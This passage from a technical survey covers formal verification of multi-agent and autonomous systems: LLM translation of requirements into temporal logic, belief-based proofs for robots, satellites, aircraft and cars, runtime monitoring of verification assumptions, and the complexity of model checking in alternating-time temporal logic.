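Fuxman and colleagues tried this on a model of university exams with 33 classes of object and 229 constraints. One assertion was that every mark corresponds to an answer. It held with one student, because the teacher starts marking only after somebody has taken the exam. With two students, the T-Tool took under a minute to find a three-step counterexample in which the teacher gives a mark to a student who has not answered.

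The auction has the same problem if the designer writes only that the auctioneer collects payment after awarding the item. The payer must be the winner if there is only one bidder, but with two bidders the auctioneer could award the item to z and charge y.

A consistency check also found a condition that stopped two students from studying the same course. Because of another fault, the teacher could not complete an exam if a student registered for it but never turned up.

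The T-Tool needs an upper limit on the number of objects of each class. Going from one to two objects of each class raised the number of true-or-false variables from 477 to 1,077, and an exhaustive search of the larger model ran out of memory. Bounded model checking could still find short examples and counterexamples. These checks cover only the requirements, so a programmer can still write an auctioneer that violates them.

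### Do methodologies make agents more correct?

The exam study shows that formalising requirements can expose faults that are hard to see in a diagram. But it is a single case study by the tool's own developers, who call the example tiny compared with real domains. The study ended with the requirements, so they did not count faults in finished software.

The evidence for Prometheus comes mostly from teaching. Padgham and Winikoff describe a second-year student who designed and implemented a manufacturing system with limited help, which suggests that non-experts can use the methodology. Padgham and colleagues report that their students' systems became substantially better after a well-defined methodology was introduced, and that documentation improved with the design editor. They give no measurements or comparison group, so better teaching or more experience with agents could also explain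 the change. This evidence makes it plausible that methodologies help people find mistakes early, but it does not show that the finished agents violate fewer requirements.

### Translation by language models

A language model can translate a sentence into logic without a goal model. Developers usually prompt it with an explanation of the notation and a few example sentences with their formulas, then ask for a formula and a list of what its symbols stand for. They can also fine-tune the model on such examples, or restrict its output at each step to symbols that keep the formula grammatical.

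A translation's grammar is much easier to get right than its meaning. On Planetarium, a benchmark from the time of GPT-4o, 96.1 per cent of translations into a planning language were well-formed. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of correct translations at only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent. Work from 2026 with small or specialised models shows a similar gap. *LTLGuard* (2026) combines grammar restrictions with retrieved examples, and *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) adds automatic repair. Tolmach and Klaus cite another result for graduate-level mathematics in Lean.

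| System | Target language | Well-formed | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on Planetarium | planning language | 96.1% | 24.8% |
| Mistral-7B alone | LTL | 10.0% | 7.1% |
| Mistral-7B with LTLGuard | LTL | 92.8% | 38.5% |
| NeuroNL2LTL | LTL | 93.7% | 27.8% |
| Agent for graduate mathematics | Lean | 89.5% | 60.5% |

NeuroNL2LTL also tests whether some run satisfies the formula and whether the formula is non-trivial. Its outputs passed every automatic test in 86.2 per cent of cases, so more than half of all outputs passed despite being wrong.

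Larger general-purpose models do much better. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, tested six models from 2025 on fifteen requirements from real documents. They ran each model five times on each requirement and judged all 450 formulas by hand. First-try accuracy ranged from 63 per cent for GPT 5-mini to 83 per cent for GPT 5.2. These percentages are not directly comparable with those in the table, because the test sets differ and Newcomb and Ochoa accepted any formula that captured the requirement. Stronger models have come out since.

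A requirement's length had little effect on how hard it was to translate. All the models correctly translated a long requirement about repeated connection attempts every time, because its wording closely matched "if" and "until". They did badly on a short one under which only the person who started a call can talk and everyone else can only listen. Only 27 per cent of the formulas for it were correct, and many covered the speaker or the listeners but not both.

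The lowest score, 17 per cent, was for a requirement that permits manual override of a system except under two conditions. With a and b for these conditions, a typical wrong answer was:

```
G((mode ∧ ¬a ∧ ¬b) → X override)
```

This formula requires that override be permitted in the next state if the mode is active and neither a nor b holds. It does not restrict override when a or b holds, so a system that always permits override satisfies it. The missing prohibition is G((a ∨ b) → ¬override). A vacuity check would not reveal the omission, because the implication's antecedent does become true in normal operation.

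Requirements about groups add another ambiguity. ATL puts ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ in front of a formula to mean that group A can enforce it. "x and y can stop z from winning" could mean that each can do so alone, or that they can do so together:

```
⟨⟨x⟩⟩ G ¬won_z ∧ ⟨⟨y⟩⟩ G ¬won_z
⟨⟨x, y⟩⟩ G ¬won_z
```

If z bids its 200, neither x with 100 nor y with 150 can outbid it alone, but together they can bid 250. So the first formula is false, and the second is true if x and y have time to pool their money.

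*Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026) introduces 1,100 examples of translation into ATL and its extension ATL*, including ambiguous sentences for which a correct answer must give both readings. On 218 test sentences, GPT-5.4 scored 85.6 per cent with a few examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 46.3 to 84.4 per cent, which is useful for companies that cannot send confidential requirements to an outside provider. Aruta and colleagues also connected their translator to VITAMIN, a model checker for such logics.

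These scores depend on the judge. A correct formula may use different names from the reference, such as "error_state" for "error", so Aruta and colleagues used language models as judges and compared six of them with human experts. The open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B agreed best with the experts and produced the figures above. GPT-5.4 as a judge gave its own translations only 63.4 per cent, mainly because it rejected harmless changes of name. Judges can also be too lenient. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of program specifications in which the judges missed a quarter of the failures.

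### Catching a wrong formula

Breaking a translation into parts makes its errors easier to find. Newcomb and Ochoa describe NL2Spec, a tool in which the model lists the parts of the sentence alongside the matching parts of the formula. A user can correct one entry without rewriting the rest. For the call requirement, such a list would show that nothing in the formula corresponds to "can only listen". The list is less helpful when each part is right but the model has combined them wrongly.

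People who do not read logic can still judge example runs. They describe a few runs, decide whether each should be allowed, and let a program evaluate the formula on them. Prometheus scenarios are a ready source of permitted runs, but the tests also need forbidden ones. In the following runs, z makes the highest offer and the last state repeats forever:

| Run | Should it pass? | Formula (1) | Formula (2) | Faulty formula with "open" |
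|---|---|---|---|---|
| z wins | yes | pass | pass | pass |
| x wins | no | fail | fail | pass |
| Nobody wins | no | pass | fail | pass |
| z and x both win | no | fail | pass | pass |

The faulty formula passes every run in the table. The table also shows why the specification needs both (1) and (2). A run where condition a holds and override is permitted would have exposed the faulty override formula in the same way. The tests can expose a misunderstanding only if at least one of the chosen runs involves it.

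A tool can find useful runs by comparing several translations of the same sentence. For "no bidder pays without winning", one translation might be G(pay_i → won_i) and another G(pay_i → F won_i). A checker can search for a run that satisfies only one of the formulas, and could find one in which bidder x pays a deposit in round 1 and wins in round 2. The tool can then show this run to the seller, who decides whether a bidder may pay before it has won. Comparing the text of the formulas is less informative, because different formulas can have the same meaning. In Newcomb and Ochoa's study, GPT 5.2 had the highest first-try accuracy but was the least likely to repeat the same formula.

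Even in a correct formula, the symbols must be matched to the right parts of the program. Poorly chosen propositions were among the most common errors in that study, and Newcomb and Ochoa suggest that developers could define the propositions before asking for a translation. In AJPF's property language, for example, a developer might define won_z as B(z, won), meaning that z believes it has won. Formula (2) could then hold for z even if the auctioneer had given the item to x and sent z the wrong message.

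## The gap between the agent's beliefs and the world

A bidder can wrongly believe it has won because the auctioneer sent it the wrong message. When an agent controls a machine, such errors usually come from sensors. A rescue robot may believe that a building is empty because its sensors missed a survivor under the rubble. If it then leaves, its decision is correct given its beliefs, even though a survivor is still inside. A model checker can prove that the robot leaves only if it believes either that it has found someone or that the building is empty, but it can't prove that the building is actually empty.

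*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) replaces properties of the world with properties of the agent's beliefs. The safety property □¬bad ("nothing bad can ever happen") becomes □B(a, ¬bad), meaning that agent a always believes that nothing bad is happening. Similarly, ◇good ("something good eventually happens") becomes ◇B(a, good). An agent with no sensors could satisfy the new safety property by starting with the belief that nothing bad is happening and never revising it.

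Fisher, Dennis and Webster give two reasons for this approach in *Verifying autonomous systems*: no model of the real world is exact, so nobody can be certain what an action will do, and we judge people in a similar way. Aircraft certification, for example, usually assumes that a pilot with the right information will try to keep the aircraft safe. With an agent, we can check this assumption, and we can distinguish a machine that knowingly chose a dangerous action from one that was misinformed. This distinction matters for assigning blame, but a passenger is equally at risk either way, so someone also has to establish how accurate the agent's beliefs are.

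### Separating the agent from the controllers

The method requires a system with separate layers. In an unmanned aircraft, for example, the agent chooses a destination and the autopilot flies there. The autopilot works with continuous quantities such as speed and angle, which can take infinitely many values, while the agent usually needs only yes-or-no facts. In the satellites that Dennis and colleagues studied, a component called the abstraction engine uses fuel pressure readings to add or remove the belief that a thruster is broken.

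Their simplest example is a robot that searches a 3-by-3 grid for a human. The method has five steps:

1. Separate the agent from the rest of the system and list its possible percepts. This robot has one, which is whether it sees a human in its current square.
2. Build an environment model in which the percepts arrive in any combination. Whenever the robot asks for percepts, the model chooses at random whether it sees a human, and the checker explores both cases.
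3. Model check the agent. AJPF proved that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it eventually believes it has been in each of the nine squares.
4. Analyse the sensors and controllers by other means, such as mathematics or testing, and write the results as formulas. Here they are that the robot believes it is in a square exactly when it is there, and believes it sees a human exactly when they share a square.
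5. Combine the results by logical deduction.

Step 5 is a proof by contradiction that the robot eventually finds a human who stays in one square. Suppose the robot never believes it sees anyone. By step 3, it at some point believes it is in the human's square. By step 4, it really is there and therefore believes it sees the human, which contradicts the supposition. An automatic theorem prover confirmed the result for the 3-by-3 grid.

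The argument fails if the human can move, because the human might always be in a different square from the robot. The theorem therefore has to include the assumption that the human stays still. If the programmer had built this assumption into the environment model's code, a reader could easily have missed it.

The same steps work for teams. Dennis and colleagues added a second robot that lifts rubble, and checked each robot separately, with messages arriving at random. The searching robot sends a message if it finds a human, and the lifting robot frees the human if it receives one. If we also assume that every message arrives, the lifting robot eventually believes the human is free. Checking the robots separately keeps each verification search small, and changing one robot's program does not require rechecking the other.

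### Percepts in any combination

If the model allows every combination of percepts, it includes whatever the real sensors report, as long as the list of percepts is complete. *Verifying autonomous systems*, a later paper by Dennis with the same title, illustrates this with a robot that has two plans: stop if there is an obstacle, and follow the path if there is a path. The robot may detect an obstacle, a path, both, or neither. If the programmer gave the second plan priority, the robot drives on when it detects both. Dennis reports that errors like this, in which several things happen at once, are typical of those the method finds.

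The number of cases to check grows quickly, because k yes-or-no percepts have 2ᵏ combinations each time they can change. Dennis's main example is a cruise control agent with four percepts: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. This gives 16 combinations after one action and 4,096 sequences after three.

Some of these sequences may be physically impossible, so the checker can report failures that would never occur. But Dennis and colleagues point out that a faulty sensor could report that the driver is braking and accelerating at the same time, even though this looks impossible.

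Assumptions about the world can reduce both problems. If the driver never presses both pedals, 12 of the 16 combinations remain. If the driver also accelerates only when it is safe, 10 remain. Building these two assumptions into the environment model cut the number of states for one property of the cruise control from 4,906 to 1,677, and the verification time from 32 minutes to 8.

Verification can miss a failure when it relies on a false assumption. *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes hypothetical cruise control software that crashes when the driver presses both pedals. The software passes verification because the model leaves out this case, then fails the first time a driver does it.

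An assumption can instead go into the formula, as in "if every message arrives, the human is eventually freed". This is safer because the assumption stays visible, but a longer formula gives the checker a larger automaton, which can make the search harder. For a satellite with three thrusters, Dennis and colleagues could include the assumptions about repairing one thruster, but adding those for the other two made the automaton too large to build in a reasonable time. Stating assumptions the other, riskier way makes the search easier.

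Even models described as unrestricted usually contain restrictions. In the satellite study, the researchers treated reasoning as instantaneous, so percepts could change only when the agent acted. The proof therefore does not cover a thruster that breaks while the agent is choosing a plan.

### Satellites and aircraft

The satellite agent has to move to the middle of a line formation and stay there. Each thruster has two fuel lines, and the agent can switch to the second if the first one breaks. The checks below assume that the satellite receives a route whenever it asks for one. The first two also assume that following the route works.

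| Thruster failures in the model | What the satellite eventually believes | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | It is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
| One thruster, always repairable | It is holding its position | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| Any of three thrusters | It is holding its position, or a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |

The researchers had tested the software in simulation, where a "gremlin" agent caused hardware failures, and on physical satellite models, which they pushed off course by hand. Model checking still found cases that the plans did not cover. In one, a thruster broke again after the agent had repaired it. In another, the agent learned of a new failure after it had abandoned the manoeuvre. The programmers added plans for both.

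For an unmanned aircraft, Fisher and colleagues took three requirements from the UK's Rules of the Air. An aircraft must turn right if another approaches head-on and there is a danger of collision. Near an aerodrome, it must make all turns to the left unless told otherwise. It must not taxi without permission. The first two became:

```
□(B objectIsApproaching → B direction(right))
□((B changeHeading ∧ B nearAerodrome ∧ ¬B toldOtherwise)
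      → ¬B direction(right))
```

AJPF proved all three requirements in an environment that simulated the aircraft's sensors, navigation and air traffic control. If the aircraft meets another head-on while turning near an aerodrome, the first formula requires the agent to believe that its direction is to the right, and the second forbids that belief. Both formulas can hold only if these conditions never occur together, for example because the agent stops navigating while it avoids a collision. Fisher and colleagues note that verification can expose inconsistencies in the rules themselves.

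Both formulas are about the agent's beliefs. If the rudder jams but the agent still believes the aircraft is turning right, the first formula holds even though the aircraft is flying straight ahead.

### Cars

Cruise control shows how a proof about an agent can be joined to a proof about physics. Loos and colleagues had used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems with continuous motion, to prove that cars following certain rules never collide. A car may accelerate only if it could still stop behind the car in front. Suppose the follower is at position x with speed v, and the leader is at position y with speed w. In the worst case, the follower accelerates at the maximum rate A for its whole reaction time ε and then brakes at only the guaranteed rate b, while the leader brakes at the maximum rate B. The distance is safe if

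x + vε + Aε²/2 + (v + Aε)²/(2b) < y + w²/(2B)

Two cars travelling at 30 metres per second must be more than about 77 metres apart if ε = 1 s, A = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s².

The cruise control agent receives the result of this calculation as the percept "safe" instead of computing it. Dennis and colleagues proved □(A accelerate → B safe), meaning that the agent accelerates only if it believes this is safe. They proved the same for changing lanes. Both results held even though the agent also had goals such as driving at the speed limit and overtaking.

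The first formula covers only part of the rule that Loos and colleagues verified. Their follower must also brake when the distance is unsafe, unless it has already stopped, so a car that holds its speed satisfies the formula but breaks the rule. The property in Dennis's later paper is closer to the rule. Once the car has believed it is safe, it must always eventually believe that it is safe or that it is braking. But "eventually" sets no deadline, and the distance calculation allows only the time ε, so another analysis must prove that the agent reacts in time.

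For a platoon, in which each vehicle automatically follows the one in front, Dennis's colleagues used UppAal, a model checker for automata with clocks. Their UppAal model contains simplified agents and exact timing, while their AJPF model contains the real agent programs and no timing. The two tools proved:

- AJPF: if a vehicle that wants to join never believes it has received the leader's agreement, it never starts to join.
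- UppAal: if a vehicle receives the leader's agreement, the vehicle in the platoon next to the joining place has already made room.

Dennis concludes that no vehicle starts to join before there is room, but the first property, as worded, is slightly too weak to support this. A vehicle that starts to join and receives the agreement a second later still satisfies the property, because it eventually believes it has the agreement. The formula B(v, agreed) R ¬A(v, join) uses the release operator to express the right order.

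*A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues, 2017) verifies a taxi agent that has to choose between collisions when it can't avoid one. The proof shows that the agent chooses an obstacle that would cause low damage if one is present, and otherwise an obstacle that would cause moderate damage. The search covered 25,465 states, with every classification of the obstacles, but only one starting position, one ride and three obstacles in fixed places. "Damage" means damage to the vehicle, so the proof doesn't show whether the agent protects pedestrians.

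### Verified ethical choice

Winfield and colleagues built a robot with a component called a consequence engine, which simulates each available action and scores the outcome for everyone involved so that the robot can choose the least harmful. In their experiments, small robots played humans heading for a hole, and the rescuing robot could drive towards them to make them turn away. It always saved a single "human". With two, it saved at least one in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent.

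Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the engine so that AJPF could check it. Their engine first keeps the actions with the best outcome for humans, and then, among these, the actions with the best outcome for the robot. Suppose a fall scores 10, a collision 4 and safety 0:

| Action | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 10 | 0 |
| a2 | 4 | 4 |
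| a3 | 0 | 10 |
| a4 | 0 | 4 |

The engine first keeps a3 and a4, then selects a4. If a4 were unavailable, it would select a3, and the robot would fall into the hole but the human would avoid a collision.

To verify the engine alone, the researchers gave it four actions and let each have any combination of four outcomes: human falls, robot falls, human collides, robot collides. That makes 16⁴ = 65,536 possible sets of predictions. AJPF proved that the engine selects an action it predicts will make a human fall only if it predicts the same for every other action. A similar theorem covers actions that make the robot fall. The engine therefore ranks predicted outcomes as its designers intended.

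This does not prove that humans stay safe. In a model with a 5-by-5 grid and two humans, AJPF proved that the robot always reaches its target, but PRISM computed that one of the humans falls into the hole with probability 0.71875. The robot first moves to a far corner, the closest it can safely get to its goal, which puts the hole between it and that human. The engine looks only one action ahead, so it cannot consider whether a harmless move may make a later rescue impossible.

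The theorem also depends on the simulator. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a human will stop before the hole, the engine correctly applies its ranking to inaccurate predictions. People still have to choose the ranking, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their language can't express some reasonable exceptions, such as letting a robot come slightly too close to a human to avoid its own destruction.

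In earlier work on aircraft, Dennis, Fisher and others verified an agent that chooses among whole plans. They proved that the agent never executes a plan it knows to be unethical if it has an ethical one, and that otherwise it chooses the least unethical plan. This result has the same limit, because the agent may execute an unethical plan without knowing that it is unethical.

### Monitoring the assumptions

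Assumptions about the environment generally can't be checked before the environment is known. In *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2016), Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues therefore combine a proof before deployment with a monitor that checks the proof's assumptions afterwards. Because a software library may change the input's format before the monitor receives it, they also prove before deployment that an alarm always corresponds to a real violation of the assumptions.

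Ferrando and colleagues, who had outlined the idea in *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, generate the environment model and the monitor from one description. This prevents the monitor from checking different assumptions from those in the proof. Developers write the description in a small language with three kinds of constraint:

- "When": the car believes the driver is accelerating only when it also believes this is safe.
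- "Before": one belief must appear before another can.
- "Cause": a certain action always produces a certain belief.

To test the monitor, the researchers removed the part of the cruise control that stopped the driver from accelerating when it was unsafe. The changed program still passed verification under the assumption that drivers accelerate only when it is safe, but failed without that assumption. They then ran the program in a motorway simulation in which the driver could accelerate at any time, and the monitor reported the violation.

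The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) describes an alarm about a violated assumption as showing when the earlier verification "becomes invalid". The theorem remains true, but its assumptions no longer hold for the current run. A safety property held up to the alarm if, until then, the environment could still have gone on to satisfy the assumptions. After the alarm, the theorem guarantees nothing. A liveness property loses its guarantee completely, because the good event it requires may not have happened yet.

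A monitor can catch violations of a safety assumption, such as "the driver never presses both pedals", but it cannot check a liveness assumption, such as "a satellite that follows its route eventually arrives", unless the engineer adds a deadline. The monitor in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) checks only safety assumptions. At each step, it compares what the robot sensed, what it did and what it sensed next.

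Monitors of this kind also depend on the robot's sensors. If a camera misses a pedestrian on an otherwise normal road, the percepts may satisfy every assumption, and the monitor raises no alarm. For neural perception, *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) computes the weakest assumption about the network's outputs under which the rest of the system is safe, and monitors those outputs for violations.

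Dennis leaves open what should happen after an alarm, but mentions logging it, handing control to a human and entering a fail-safe mode. In a survey of 34 practitioners, *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), the most common way of handling violations and errors was to notify a human operator (30 per cent), followed by handing over control (20 per cent). A fail-safe mode needs its own proof, which must not rely on the assumption that has just failed. Such a mode is usually simple, so engineers may be able to verify it for every combination of percepts, even if doing so for the whole agent would take too long.

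### Robots in nuclear stores

Recent work on hazardous environments uses small safety components of this kind. Benjumea and colleagues verified the agent that stops their nuclear inspection robot near obstacles. They also used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that proves code meets its specification.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear storage facility and measures radiation. A safety controller switches it between three modes: Patrol, in which it works normally; Caution, in which it continues at reduced speed; and Emergency Retrieval, in which it halts until someone recovers it. The paper uses PRISM to compute the probabilities of different mission outcomes. These matter because a robot that halted at the first reading would be safe but could not do its job. Halting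 is also a fail-safe only for machines that can safely stay still, which most aircraft cannot do.

Operators could also check the agent's beliefs directly. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) propose a rover for nuclear waste stores that can explain its decisions, though they had not built it. If an operator asked why it had changed its route, the rover could answer that it believes there is an obstacle ahead and show the camera image, so the operator could see whether the obstacle is real.

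An inspector could also ask why the rover can't go to a certain point. The agent would try out the instruction without moving, and might answer that the point is too close to a waste drum on its map. This would test whether the agent obeys the safety rule, but if someone has moved the drum since the map was made, the rover could still drive too close to it.

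## What groups of agents can bring about

The proofs described so far concern plans that agents already have. A seller may also want to know what bidders could achieve with other plans, for example whether two of them could always beat the third by working together.

### The auction as a game

A concurrent game structure describes agents that act at the same time. It has five parts:

- a finite set of agents
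- a finite set of states, including an initial state
- the actions available to each agent in each state
- a transition function, which gives the next state for each combination of one action per agent
- a list of the facts that are true in each state

Here is a simplified auction in which z always bids its 200, while x and y first decide whether to pool their money:

- Start: x asks y for money or stays silent, and y gives its money or keeps it. If x asks and y gives, the next state is Pooled. Otherwise it is Separate.
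- Pooled: x has 250 and either bids it or passes. The next state is Won if x bids and Lost if it passes.
- Separate: x can bid at most 100 and y at most 150. The next state is Lost.
- Won: x has the item, and the fact "won" is true. The game stays here.
- Lost: z has the item. The game stays here.

Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman presented ATL as a logic for such games in *Alternating-time temporal logic* (2002). An agent's strategy assigns an action to each history, a finite sequence of states. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true in a state if the members of A have strategies that make ψ true in every run from that state, whatever the other agents do.

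At Start, ⟨⟨x, y⟩⟩ F won is true because x can ask y for money, y can give it, and x can then bid 250. The formula ⟨⟨x⟩⟩ F won is false because y may keep its money, and ⟨⟨y⟩⟩ F won is false because x may stay silent.

Now suppose z can borrow 100 and raise its bid to 300. In Pooled, z can then bid either 200 or 300, and ⟨⟨x, y⟩⟩ F won becomes false. But x still wins in some run, because z may decide not to borrow. A branching-time formula meaning "on some future, x wins" therefore stays true, as does ⟨⟨x, y, z⟩⟩ F won, since z could help the other two by not borrowing.

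Sometimes neither side can enforce its goal. Suppose the auctioneer sells two identical items at the same moment in separate rooms. The pair x and y, with their 250, and z, with its 300, can each enter only one room. The pair gets an item if and only if z chooses the other room. If both sides choose at once, the pair cannot guarantee that it gets an item, and z cannot guarantee that it stops them.

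An ATL formula describes what agents could do, so it can be true even if their programs never do it. In the auction program, x and y have a winning strategy, but x sometimes loses by bidding before y's pledge arrives.

### Computing what a group can enforce

To evaluate ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F goal, a checker works backwards from the set of states where the goal holds. It repeatedly adds each state in which A has a joint action that leads into the set whatever the other agents do, until the set stops growing. The formula is true in exactly the states of the final set.

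| Step | x and y, z bids 200 | x alone, z bids 200 | x and y, z can borrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of search | Won | Won | Won |
| After one round | Won, Pooled | Won, Pooled | Won |
| After two rounds | Won, Pooled, Start | Won, Pooled | Won |
| Is the formula true at Start? | yes | no | no |

The backward search for the shopping agent added a state only if all its arrows led into the set. For a group of agents, one suitable joint action is enough to add a state, because the group chooses its own actions.

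For a safety goal, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ G safe, the checker instead starts with all the safe states and removes each one in which A has no joint action certain to keep the game inside the set. If the goal is that z never gets the item, in the version where z bids 200, the checker starts with every state except Lost and removes Separate, which always leads to Lost. Start, Pooled and Won remain, so x and y can keep the item from z.

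The time needed to check a formula grows linearly with the formula's length and the size of the game, according to Alur and colleagues. But the size of the game includes every combination of the agents' actions. Ten bidders with five actions each have almost 10 million combinations in a single state. The game also has a fixed number of agents, so it cannot describe an auction that any number of bidders may join.

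### What richer logics cost

In ATL, each ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ applies to a single temporal operator, while in ATL* it can apply to any LTL formula. Suppose x stands in a lobby with one door to a bank and another to the auction, and each room leads back to the lobby. The ATL* formula ⟨⟨x⟩⟩ (F bank ∧ F auction) means that x has one strategy that takes it to both rooms. This strategy needs memory, because an agent that always does the same thing in the lobby only ever visits one of the rooms. With ATL's simpler goals, memory makes no difference as long as the agents see the whole state.

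Neither logic can refer to a particular strategy twice. This rules out the statement that a set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, which means that no agent could do better by changing only its own strategy. Strategy Logic gives strategies names. Its formula ∃s means "there is a strategy s", and (x, s) means that x uses s. If each bidder simply wants to win, the following formula says that an equilibrium exists:

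```
∃s ∃t ∃u (x,s)(y,t)(z,u)
    [ ((∃v (x,v) F x_wins) → F x_wins)
    ∧ ((∃v (y,v) F y_wins) → F y_wins)
    ∧ ((∃v (z,v) F z_wins) → F z_wins) ]
```

Each line in the brackets means that if a bidder could win by switching to some strategy v, it already wins.

*ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) lists how hard model checking is for these logics. The results assume that every agent sees the whole state (perfect information) and remembers the whole history (perfect recall).

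| Logic | What it adds | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| ATL | abilities with one temporal operator | polynomial time |
| ATL* | abilities with any LTL goal | doubly exponential time |
| One-goal Strategy Logic | named strategies, with restrictions | doubly exponential time |
| Strategy Logic | named strategies without restrictions | non-elementary |

Doubly exponential means growth like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is about 4 billion for n = 5 and 18 billion billion for n = 6. Alur and colleagues relate the complexity of ATL* to program synthesis, because proving that a strategy exists for an LTL goal amounts to finding a program that achieves it. "Non-elementary" means the time grows even faster, so that no fixed tower of exponentials can bound it.

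*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026) extends ATL* by requiring that the strategy that achieves a temporal goal also secure a certain long-run average payoff. For example, a bidder might have one strategy that wins every round and another that avoids losses by staying out, but no strategy that does both. Checking the two requirements separately would miss this. The complexity stays doubly exponential if each guarantee concerns a single payoff.

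These results give running time in terms of the number of states in the game, but large games are usually described with variables rather than state by state. A description with 30 yes-or-no variables fits on a page and can define a game with about a billion states. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking ATL properties with perfect information takes time exponential in the length of such a description. The polynomial result therefore doesn't guarantee that a game with a short description can be checked quickly.

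### When agents cannot see everything

Bidders usually do not know how much money their rivals have. A game with imperfect information represents this kind of ignorance by adding a relation for each agent that links the states the agent cannot tell apart. The agent's strategy must then be uniform, meaning it prescribes the same action after histories the agent cannot distinguish.

In the auction with two rooms, suppose z now chooses its room first. If x and y can see where z went, they enter the other room and get an item. If they cannot, their strategy has to send them to the same room wherever z went, and z may already be there. So ⟨⟨x, y⟩⟩ F won is true at the start of this game with perfect information and false without it.

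Once z has entered room 1, "go to room 2" is a winning strategy, but x and y do not know this. Whether they have the ability to win now depends on the definition. They do under the objective semantics, which only requires a strategy to succeed from the actual state. The subjective semantics requires it to succeed from every state the members of the group consider possible, so by that definition they do not. The subjective reading is the useful one for software that has to choose a room by itself.

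If agents have imperfect information but perfect recall, no algorithm can decide every ATL formula. Alur and colleagues announced this on the basis of unpublished work by Yannakakis, and Dima and Ţiplea (2011), in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*, published a formal proof. They showed how to turn any Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with a head that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, into a game with three agents. Agents 1 and 2 try to remain in states labelled "ok". They can do so forever exactly if the machine never halts:

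1. Agent 3 chooses between branches, which creates many possible histories.
2. Each history carries one piece of the tape, either a cell or a separator between two cells. At every second step, the histories of that length together spell out the whole tape, including the position of the head.
3. Agent 1 cannot distinguish the history of a cell from that of the separator to its right. Agent 2 cannot distinguish the history of this separator from that of the next cell.
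4. Suppose the head is on cell 2 and the machine's rules tell it to move right. In the history of cell 2, agent 1 has to name the correct rule, because any other action leads to an error state. It must then name the same rule in the history of the separator.
5. In the history of the separator, agent 2 has to repeat the rule to avoid the error state. It must then also name the rule in the history of cell 3, and this puts the head on cell 3. For a move to the left, the two agents swap roles.
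6. If the machine halts, there is no correct rule to name, and the game enters the error state.

An algorithm that could evaluate ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ G ok in every such game would solve the halting problem. The game is finite because each state holds only one piece of the tape, but the tape can grow indefinitely because there is no limit on the number of histories.

### Restrictions that restore decidability

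The undecidability proof assumes agents that remember everything and two partners who each see something the other does not. Dropping either assumption makes the problem decidable.

A memoryless strategy depends only on what the agent observes now. There are finitely many such strategies, so a checker can in principle try them all, although an agent with 20 distinguishable observations and three actions already has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Malvone (2023), in *The Impact of Strategies and Information in Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems*, compares the resulting complexities:

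| Logic, with imperfect information | Memoryless | Perfect recall |
|---|---|---|
| ATL | Δ₂ᴾ-complete | undecidable |
| ATL* | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |
| Strategy Logic | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |
| ATL with natural strategies | Δ₂ᴾ-complete | PSPACE-complete |

Δ₂ᴾ is the class of problems a checker can solve in polynomial time if it can call a solver for NP problems, counting each call as one step. PSPACE is the class of problems it can solve with polynomial memory, though the time may grow exponentially.

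A group's memoryless strategy for an LTL goal also works if the agents have memory. A group without such a strategy might still achieve the goal by remembering something, such as which rooms it has already visited. Modellers can allow for limited memory by storing it in the state, which increases the number of states.

He and colleagues show that short descriptions make checking harder here too. When complexity is measured against the description's length, checking memoryless ATL with imperfect information rises from Δ₂ᴾ to a class called Pᴺᴱˣᴾ, in which the solver, whose running time isn't counted, handles problems whose solutions can take exponential time just to check. This corrects a 2015 result that put the problem in a smaller class. Under this measure ATL* is no harder than ATL, so they suggest investigating whether MCMAS, a checker that supports memoryless ATL, could be extended efficiently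 to ATL*.

Model checking ATL* is decidable for agents with perfect recall if their information forms a hierarchy, in which each agent sees at least as much as the one below it. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2017) prove this in *Decidability results for ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall*, and show that the problem remains decidable if the order changes during the game. Agents x and y form such a hierarchy if x can see everything y sees, but not if each has a private budget that the other cannot see. Model checking still takes non-elementary time, so an algorithm exists but may not finish on a system of useful size. The problem is also decidable if all members of a group share their observations, but this assumes reliable communication.

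Natural strategies limit how complicated a strategy may be. A natural strategy is an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action, and the agent follows the first rule whose condition holds. In the auction where z bids 200, x and y could use these:

```
x:   pooled → bid 250
     true   → ask
y:   true   → give
```

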